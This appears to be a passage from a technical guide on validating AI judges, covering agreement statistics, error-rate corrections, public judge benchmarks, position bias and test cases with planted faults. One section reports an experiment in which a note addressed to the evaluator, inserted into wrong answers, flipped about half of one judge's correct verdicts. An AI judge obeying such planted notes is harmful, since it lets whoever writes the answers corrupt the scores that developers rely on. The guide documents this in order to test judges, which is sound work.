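Each way of handling abstentions measures something different. Leaving them out measures how good the judge is when both raters give a definite verdict. A judge can improve this figure by abstaining on hard cases, so it means little without the share of cases covered. Counting abstentions as "unmet" suits a scoring system that awards points only for "met", because abstaining and "unmet" then have the same effect on the score. Keeping abstention as a third verdict tests whether the judge abstains on the same cases as the experts, which matters if its abstentions go to a person for review.

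In the German exam study, leaving out abstentions would have hidden how rarely most of the AI evaluators abstained. Yet almost none of the 24 papers on AI judges that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed presented the handling of abstentions as a deliberate choice.

### Confidence intervals for clustered items

The 93.1% agreement in the LongDS-Bench audit would have a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points if the 450 answers were independent, but they are not. The sample includes 75 answers from the sports domain, which has only three tasks, so many of these answers share the same data and definitions. If the reference answer to a question is ambiguous, the judge may make the same mistake on several models' answers.

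A common approximation for the number of independent items that a clustered sample is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of items, m is the number in each cluster and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 75 answers from three tasks are worth only about 13 independent ones.

The bootstrap accounts for clusters without an estimate of r. The tester randomly draws as many tasks as the original sample had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic on all their answers. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Xu, Lu and colleagues use this method for the models' scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 31.9% on sports, with an interval from 0% to 64.3%. With three tasks, such an interval is roughly the range from the worst task's score to the best task's, and the only remedy is to add more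 tasks.

Rubrics have the same structure, because one misreading of an answer can affect several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend drawing whole answers with all their criteria, not single criteria. A study can pool all criteria before calculating kappa, or calculate kappa for each criterion and take the average. In a pooled figure, good agreement on a common, easy criterion can hide poor agreement on a rare, hard one.

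### Comparing the judge with human agreement

Whether a kappa of 0.6 is good depends on how well the experts agree with one another. Each answer in the LongDS-Bench audit had only one human reviewer, so we don't know whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a yes/no decision on whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test calls for at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The tester leaves out one annotator, say Anna, and checks on each item whether she or the judge better matches the other annotators. If the judge agrees with the others that a comment is toxic and Anna doesn't, the judge wins that item. If the judge and Anna match the others equally well, the item counts for both. The tester then compares the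 share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Anna with the share on which Anna did at least as well as the judge. The judge gets a small advantage because it is cheaper, and a significance test guards against a lucky result. The tester repeats this for each annotator and adjusts for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

At least one of six models passed the test with some type of prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. But the test requires the same people to label every item, so it can't be used on many crowdsourced datasets or on any dataset where experts each label only a few items.

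*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It compares agreement within the all-human panels to agreement within the mixed panels. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If human agreement on a chance-corrected scale is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panels must reach at least 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

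The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35.3%. The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each judge used the best of five prompting methods, though choosing the method after seeing the results makes that figure somewhat optimistic. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is poor evidence that the judge will pass on another. About 100 items were often sufficient for the test.

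A pass means the judge is about as good as one typical annotator, which is a lower standard than being as good as the panel's consensus. Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass, because they are easier to match and the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test checks whether the judge preserves what the annotators' labels have in common, so its result means little if the labels have almost nothing in common. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group if every group's view matters.

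### Correcting a measured rate

Judges are often used to estimate how common something is. Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers as harmful. Earlier tests showed that it catches 85% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones by mistake. If the true share of harmful answers is t, the judge will flag 0.85t + 0.05(1 − t) of all answers. Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate),

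which here is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 8.75%. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The raw rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the true rate at which the bias changes sign. For this judge it is 25%, where false alarms and misses cancel out. The raw rate of harm is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when it is above.

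*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to test whether the share of harmful answers is below a limit. It converts the limit into a threshold for the judge's flagged rate. If the limit is 5%, and the judge has an 85% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 0.05 + (0.85 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9%. The developer then tests whether the flagged rate is convincingly below 9%, allowing for uncertainty in all three rates.

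That uncertainty can be large. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from 5 mistakes on 100 harmless answers, the real rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. The corrected estimate would then range from about 12% down to 1%, even if the catch rate were known exactly. When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate applies to most answers, so labeling more harmless answers often narrows the estimate the most.

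The correction also becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. Suppose a judge catches 20% of harmful answers, flags 10% of harmless ones, and flags 12% of answers overall. The corrected estimate is that 20% of answers are harmful. If the false-alarm rate is really 11%, the estimate falls to 11%, and if it is 9%, the estimate rises to 27%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, before anyone relies on a corrected figure.

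### When error rates differ between models

A judge's error rates measured on one model may not apply to another, because one model's faults may be harder to spot. Suppose the judge also flags 12% of a second model's answers, but catches only 65% of that model's harmful answers and still wrongly flags 5% of its harmless ones. The true rate of harmful answers is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 11.7%, a third higher than the first model's, even though the judge flagged the same share of answers from both.

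Fiedler found a severe case of this when judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval that included zero, but it ran from Gemma 3 being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

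A shared correction can also mislead when the judges' measured error rates are similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the same two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' measured error rates did not clearly differ from one model to the other. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

The LongDS-Bench audit shows that a corrected score can depend heavily on which of the judge's figures a tester carries over to a new model. If the judge passes 10% of the new model's answers, and its passes and fails are right as often as before, 12.7% of the answers are correct. If instead the judge keeps the rates at which it passed correct and incorrect answers across the whole benchmark (about 94% and 6.5%), the corrected figure is 4%. Neither assumption is obviously right for a much weaker model. A tester can avoid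 choosing between them by labelling a sample of that model's own answers.

It may still be possible to rank models without reference labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that yes/no verdicts rank models correctly, given enough data, if the judge has the same error rates for all of them and is more likely to pass a correct answer than an incorrect one. Under these conditions, models that give more correct answers get more passes.

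With three or more score levels, this no longer holds. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3. It gives model A 20% ones, 60% twos and 20% threes, and model B 30%, 40% and 30%, so both average 2. If the judge marks half of all true threes down to 2, the true averages are 2.2 for A and 2.3 for B. If it marks half of all true ones up to 2, they are 1.8 for A and 1.7 for B. More scores from the same judge can't show which model is better, but a few expert labels could show which mistake the judge is making.

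### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines a large number of judge verdicts with a small number of expert labels for the same model. It takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the experts and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on labelled answers).

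Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers, and experts label another 500 drawn at random from the same material. Of those 500, the judge flags 65 (13%) and the experts flag 45 (9%), with 40 flagged by both. The estimated share of the 10,000 that experts would flag is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%. The tester doesn't need to know the judge's error rates, because the difference between 9% and 13% measures their combined effect. If the tester chose the labelled answers by the judge's verdict instead of at random, the calculation needs the same weighting as before.

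In this example, the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts reduce the margin of error only slightly, from 2.5 percentage points with the experts' 500 labels alone to 2.2. A refined version, PPI++, sets the judge's weight according to how closely its verdicts follow the experts'. Here the best weight is a little over half, which gives an estimate of 8.4% with a margin of 1.8 points. Experts would need to label about 960 answers to be that precise without the judge.

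PPI++ also works better with poor judges. As the judge's verdicts become less informative, PPI++ reduces their weight towards zero and relies more on the expert labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Its main drawback is that each model needs its own labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any method of this kind can save. For yes/no verdicts, the most that a judge can multiply the value of the expert labels is

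1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This ceiling applies to every method that uses randomly chosen labels and gets the right answer on average, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.50, so 500 labels can never do the work of more than about 1,000.

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge's accuracy is no higher than the model's own score. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the labels. To see why, suppose the model gets 95 answers in 100 right, so the tester is trying to count five mistakes. A judge with 95% accuracy also makes five mistakes in 100, as many as it is supposed to count.

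This limit applies even when agreement is high. A judge that passes 95% of that model's answers at random will agree with the truth 90.5% of the time and even produce the right overall score. But its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong, so using it does not reduce the number of labels needed.

In experiments with yes/no verdicts on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama-2 7B. Most savings were well below that. Savings rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

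The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to ten. So a judge that can run a program's tests may save far more expert time than one that must solve each problem itself.

### Separating the sources of disagreement with regression

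A single agreement figure can't show whether a judge is harsh in general, favours certain models or is simply inconsistent. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from UK AISI, use regression to separate these effects. Regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others fixed. In its simplest form, their model is

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-and-model effect.

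The last term, called an interaction, shows whether a grader treats one model differently from the others. Suppose experts give model A an average of 7 and model B an average of 6, while the judge gives both 6.5. The judge's overall average matches the experts', so its grader effect is zero. But it scores A half a point lower than the experts do and B half a point higher, which the interaction would reveal. If B comes from the same developer as the judge, favouritism is a plausible explanation.

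The tester can add other terms in the same way, such as one for each question or one for the length of the answer. Longer answers may really be better, so a useful check is whether length raises the judge's scores more than it raises the experts' scores for the same answers.

For scores from 1 to 10, the framework assumes an underlying scale of quality that each grader divides into ten ranges, so it doesn't have to treat the difference between a 3 and a 4 as equal to the difference between an 8 and a 9. The framework gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted model to simulate new scores and calculate agreement on them thousands of times, which gives a range for the agreement statistic. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the framework, also simulates what agreement would be without the systematic biases.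 Correcting the biases is worthwhile if agreement rises sharply in this simulation. If it barely changes, most of the disagreement is noise, and changing the judge's average leniency won't help.

The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover effects the researchers built in, but not how large those effects are in real judges. The results also depend on including the right factors in the regression. If a judge favours confident wording and the regression has no term for it, the effect may look like a bias towards whichever model writes most confidently.

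### Comparing systems of similar ability

Developers often use a judge to compare two versions of a model, but even high agreement may not be enough to show which is better. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of answers can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, two models' true scores must differ by more than 2(1 − r) to guarantee a correct ranking, which is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement.

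A judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose it grades questions with two possible answers according to its own opinion, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some others. Each extra correct answer then contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B judged ten leading models on multiple-choice questions. It answered 79% of the questions correctly itself, but its ranking of the models was very different from the correct one.

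*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for popular benchmarks that use judges. One of them, AlpacaEval, has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. AlpacaEval's developers validated it by comparing its ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. But the models ranked in such validations often differ widely in ability, while model developers usually compare similar ones.

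The researchers therefore calculated Kendall's correlation between the two rankings again, using only pairs of models with similar AlpacaEval scores. For the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length, the correlation was 0.87 across all pairs, 0.73 for pairs less than ten points apart, 0.52 for pairs less than five points apart, and only 0.20 for pairs less than two points apart. Ignoring ties, the judge and the human voters put about 93% of all pairs in the same order, but only about 60% of those less than two points apart. Two points is a typical improvement in papers that use the benchmark.

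The judge's errors probably don't explain all of the fall in correlation. Votes on Chatbot Arena are noisy too, and people may not consistently prefer one of two models of nearly equal ability. There are also fewer close pairs, so the correlations for the narrowest gaps are unstable. Even so, a developer who sees a two-point gain on AlpacaEval has little reason to expect that people would prefer the new version.

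Xu, Gaur and colleagues recommend validating a judge on pairs of systems as close in ability as those it will compare. The reference model should also be close in ability to the models under test. If it is much stronger, both models being compared lose to it on almost every prompt, and their scores are little help in telling which is better.

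## Using public benchmarks of judges

A public benchmark of judges is a ready-made set of reference labels. Each item usually contains a prompt and two or more answers, and the label records which answer is better. The judge's score is the share of items on which it picks that answer. Running a new judge on the benchmark costs little because somebody else has paid for the labels. The score's meaning depends on where the labels came from and what counts as a correct verdict.

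### How the three best-known benchmarks work

MT-Bench takes its labels from human preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better or whether they tied. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the voters ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

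Preferences are weak labels for hard questions, because people may vote for a wrong answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead built *JudgeBench* from questions with checkable answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge can't use differences in style between models to identify the correct one. This method makes the test hardest for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers.

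JudgeBench largely measures whether a judge can work out the answer itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions when asked directly and chose the correct answer in 56.6% of the pairs when judging. Tan and colleagues tested three other models both ways, and each also had fairly similar scores for solving and judging, although all four models were better at writing correct programs than at recognising them.

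RewardBench was built for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score for use in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes its four parts: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each of the 2,985 prompts has a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Some pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and people checked their labels by hand. In other pairs, one response is objectively better, as when a working program is paired with a buggy one. The overall score therefore combines subjective preference with correctness.

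### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having models judge pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 preferred whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.

Testers usually correct for position bias by running the judge on both orders of each pair, but they treat inconsistent verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count them as ties, while Tan and colleagues, in JudgeBench, count them as errors. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and changes its choice on the other 30%. It scores 60% under JudgeBench's rule and 75% if the tester averages its accuracy over the two orders. A judge that guessed afresh in each order would score only 25% under JudgeBench's rule,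 rather than 50%, yet Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with their simplest prompt as no better than random.

Order matters even more if the correct answer always comes first. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that a standard way of loading RewardBench puts every chosen (correct) response first. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores 100%. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 for every judge because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues randomised the order before their own tests.

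### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Those tests covered 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with about 541,000 judgments made in March and April 2026. Norman and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with the benchmarks' labels, repeated many of the tests three to five times, and swapped the order of the answers. They turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so some judges may do better in normal use.

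| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 2,391 | 350 | 2,981 |
| Lowest kappa | 0.376 | 0.271 | 0.616 |
| Highest kappa | 0.511 | 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Rank of Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank of Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Rank of MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all of them. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14).

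Much of this movement occurs because the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench. The kappas of all 21 fall within a range of 0.135, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench, and neighbours in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.007 on average. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 2,391 comparisons come from just 80 questions, so chance could explain many of the places in that ranking. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 84.1% and 84.8% of MT-Bench's non-tied labels, but scored 66.4% and 95.6% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench scores would be far more useful to a team choosing between these two judges to check mathematics.

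Two judges gave almost identical verdicts when tests were repeated, but were strongly biased towards one position. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest score of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, and chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. Repeating a test in the same order can only detect random variation, so a judge can score highly and still be biased, though Norman and colleagues call this a paradox.

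Measuring only how often each position wins can also miss part of the problem. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen 3 8B did (18.1% and 18.9%), but MiniMax's changes went in both directions, so it chose each position about half the time. Some of its changes were probably random, as its test-retest score was only 0.888. Testers therefore also need to measure how often a swap changes the verdict. They should do so on items as hard as those the judge will see, because the average rate of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench.

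### Testing the headline gap between agreement and kappa

The study's most striking claim is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues say that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and explain this by a chance agreement of one third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. The arithmetic does not work. With chance at one third, 85% agreement gives

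κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

With two evenly split labels, chance is one half and kappa is 0.70. To get 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%.

The two figures probably differ because they cover different items. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues' original results show the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were excluded (a kappa of 0.70), but on only 66% when they were included (a kappa of 0.49).

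A rough calculation shows that ties can produce the whole gap. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, of which people had called 87 (22%) a tie. Suppose a judge never calls a tie and agrees with people on 83% of the other comparisons, the average in Norman and colleagues' study. It then agrees with people on 65% of all comparisons, against 39% expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.42, close to the study's average of 0.44.

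On the other two benchmarks, most of the gap between agreement and kappa is the judges' error rate. With two evenly split labels, kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement, so the gap is 1 − A. The judges averaged 91% agreement on RewardBench and 79% on JudgeBench, so the gaps should be 9 and 21 points, and the reported gaps average about 10 and 24. Here too, some verdicts may have counted in one figure but not the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of JudgeBench's labels, which should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.841.

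So the gap is poor evidence that judges' agreement is due to luck, but it does show that agreement figures excluding ties don't measure whether a judge recognises answers of equal quality. The human figures also help explain why MT-Bench scores are so close together. With ties included, people agreed with one another on 63% of votes, a kappa of about 0.45, and some of the 21 judges score above that level and others below it.

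### Current benchmarks and scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, puts one correct answer among four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real, previously unpublished conversations. One part contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether a reward model prefers every correct answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

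Other benchmarks isolate one skill or weakness. LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instructions. RM-Bench varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, and its hardest pairs combine a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench, but on RM-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

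Subramanian tested judges on these benchmarks in autumn 2026. Most of the judges were "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without generating text. The table includes two of them, DReX-Max and the small Kev-4B, alongside the general-purpose models.

| Accuracy (%) | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar | MT-Bench, no ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 88.5 | 91.4 | not tested |
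| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | 87.8 | 89.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 57.3 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

These scores depend on the set-up as much as on the model. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score by almost nine points. Subramanian measured 70.1% for Haiku 5.5, while Norman and colleagues measured 83.1% for the older Haiku 4.5. The two studies combined results from the two answer orders differently, and Subramanian let the judge give only a verdict and a probability, without an explanation. Giving the judge a reference answer can make an even larger difference. Kev-4B's score rose from 66.6% to 88.0% when it was given one written by GPT-5.6. A team whose judge will have an answer key should therefore not reject a cheap model because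 of a low JudgeBench score.

### Benchmarks for judging agents

Several benchmarks test judges on long records of an agent's actions rather than on single answers. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on web agents with expert labels and found that the judges overestimated success. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes the same comparison for agents that operate phones. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) has judges grade agents' calls to software tools, with separate grades for the choice of tool, its settings, the order of the calls and whether the calls cover the request.

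Sometimes a judge errs because the record lacks the evidence it needs. *OSReward* classifies the errors made by judges of computer-use agents. Some are failures of judgement, such as failing a successful run because it took an unexpected route. Others occur when something goes wrong midway through a run and leaves no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing account. A more capable model given the same material might still accept that run.

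A judge that can open files, rerun code or query a database could catch such cases. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test preferences, so they give little credit for finding missing evidence. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is one attempt to fill this gap, with tasks where the judge can inspect the agent's environment.

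### Saturation, leakage and wrong labels

A benchmark is saturated when good judges score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates them. MT-Bench was saturated early, because people agree with one another only about 81% of the time even when ties are excluded. JudgeBench is nearly saturated. The best score in the original paper and its updates was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning is now about six pairs out of 350. New answers can make the test harder again. Four decision models that scored 81% to 85% on pairs written by GPT-4o scored only 74% to 78% on pairs written by Claude.

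High scores may also come from leakage, where test items or close copies end up in a judge's training data. Tan and colleagues suspected this in RewardBench's mathematics and coding parts, where the best model had already reached 97% in 2024. Developers commonly train reward models on the dataset that supplied the mathematics items.

Wrong labels offer one way to detect leakage. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three question-answering benchmarks, using the responses of 114 models. Their method relies on the fact that stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones. For each item they fitted the curve

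P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is a model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve and c the weakest models' chance of matching the label. σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match. If the data fit better with d = 0 than with d = 1, stronger models are moving away from the label, and it is probably wrong.

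The method flagged 874 items. In a check by strong models, 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. In one flagged item about business etiquette in Japan, the label favoured an answer claiming that women are expected to lead meetings. Some errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks had copied, and others came from rules for producing labels automatically.

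One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong preference labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. It also scored highest on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which.

The check relied on strong models, which often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors by leading judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench. Six such judges provided about as much independent evidence as two. People should therefore review the flagged items before anyone corrects the benchmark. Until then, the highest scores are unreliable because a judge gains points by matching wrong labels.

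### Using a benchmark to make a shortlist

Public benchmarks are mainly useful for ruling out weak candidates before paying for labels on one's own material. The benchmark should test a decision similar to the one the judge will make in the intended task. For example, a judge of factual answers should be tested on correctness, and a judge of writing style on agreement with human preferences. Norman and colleagues' validation protocol calls for at least one correctness benchmark and at least one human-preference benchmark.

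Scores on the part of a benchmark relevant to the team's task are more useful than the overall average. In Malik and colleagues' results, the Skywork model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall (84.1% to 79.5%) but lower on mathematics (77.6% to 89.8%). The team should also run the candidates with the prompt, reasoning setting and reference answers it plans to use. Small differences should not decide which candidates make the list, because a score of 90% on 350 independent items has a margin of error of about three points.

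If no benchmark fits the task, a model's general ability is still a reasonable guide to how well it will judge. Subramanian found that across 12 decision models, scores on a leaderboard with no judging tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on three judge benchmarks. Judges shortlisted this way then need testing on expert labels from the task and on cases built to expose their likely faults.

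### What a high score cannot show

A high score on ordinary answers does not show that a judge will resist manipulation. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the incorrect answers in JudgeBench and LLMBar. Without the note, DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide scored almost the same on LLMBar (88.3% and 88.5%). The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

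A judge's score on old outputs also doesn't show how it will handle newer ones. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had judges assess code changes from 35 public versions of coding agents on 250 software problems, using the programs' own tests as the reference. The judges accepted failed changes more often when the agent was more capable. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent on the same problems, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. Retesting the judges on a fixed benchmark would not have revealed this, because the judges had not changed. Correcting for errors measured on the previous agent version raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

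A benchmark may also reward something other than what the user needs. On a set of customer-service tasks, Li found that one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the company cares about that habit.

The ultimate purpose of a reward model is to train a better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores were good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but less reliable predictors of training results. Those results could fall sharply if the reward model and the model being trained came from different families, so a lower-scoring reward model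 from the same family may be better.

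## Building test cases with planted faults and harmless changes

A judge that does well on public benchmarks still needs testing on the faults that matter for its own task, and those faults may be too rare in real material to collect. A tester can create them by editing items whose correct verdict is known. The judge's verdict should change when an edit plants a fault, such as a wrong number, but stay the same when the edit is harmless, such as a new layout.

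Harmless changes alone can't expose a judge whose verdict never moves, and planted faults alone can't expose one that flags everything. In the study of clinical agents, Ghafouri therefore scored judges by paired discrimination. This is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flags only the original. It equals Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate), so a judge that flags everything scores zero. Of the six judges, gpt-oss-120b caught the most faults (96%) but also flagged 14% of the originals. Gemma 3 27B caught 85% and flagged 3%, and its discrimination was slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.77. (The rates don't subtract exactly because an original counts once for each faulty copy made from it.)

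Harmless changes also show whether a judge reacts to any edit, even one that adds no fault. Suppose a judge flags 5% of originals, 60% of faulty copies and 40% of harmlessly edited copies. Its discrimination, the flag rate on faulty copies minus the rate on originals, is 0.55. But harmless edits alone raise the flag rate by 0.35, so most of that discrimination comes from the editing rather than the faults.

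Both kinds of edit have precedents in software testing. In mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, a programmer puts one small bug into a copy of a program, for example by changing "<" to "≤", and runs the program's tests. If every test passes, the tests have a gap. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, is for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.2, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug.

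### One item, edited in every way

Suppose a train company's chatbot answers questions about refunds. Under the policy, customers can claim until 28 days after travel, they need their booking number, and the company deducts £5. A judge should pass a reply only if it states all three conditions and adds nothing the policy doesn't support.

| Edit | Reply | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | You can claim a refund until 28 days after travel. We deduct £5. You need your booking number. | Pass |
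| Wrong value | "28 days" becomes "38 days" | Fail |
| Reversed meaning | The first sentence becomes "You cannot claim a refund after travel." | Fail |
| Omission | The sentence about the £5 is missing | Fail |
| Unsupported addition | "We also refund seat reservations." | Fail |
| New layout | The same words as three bullet points | Pass |
| Paraphrase | You have until 28 days after your journey to ask for your money back, less £5. Please have your booking number ready. | Pass |
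| Longer | The original, with a polite greeting and closing | Pass |
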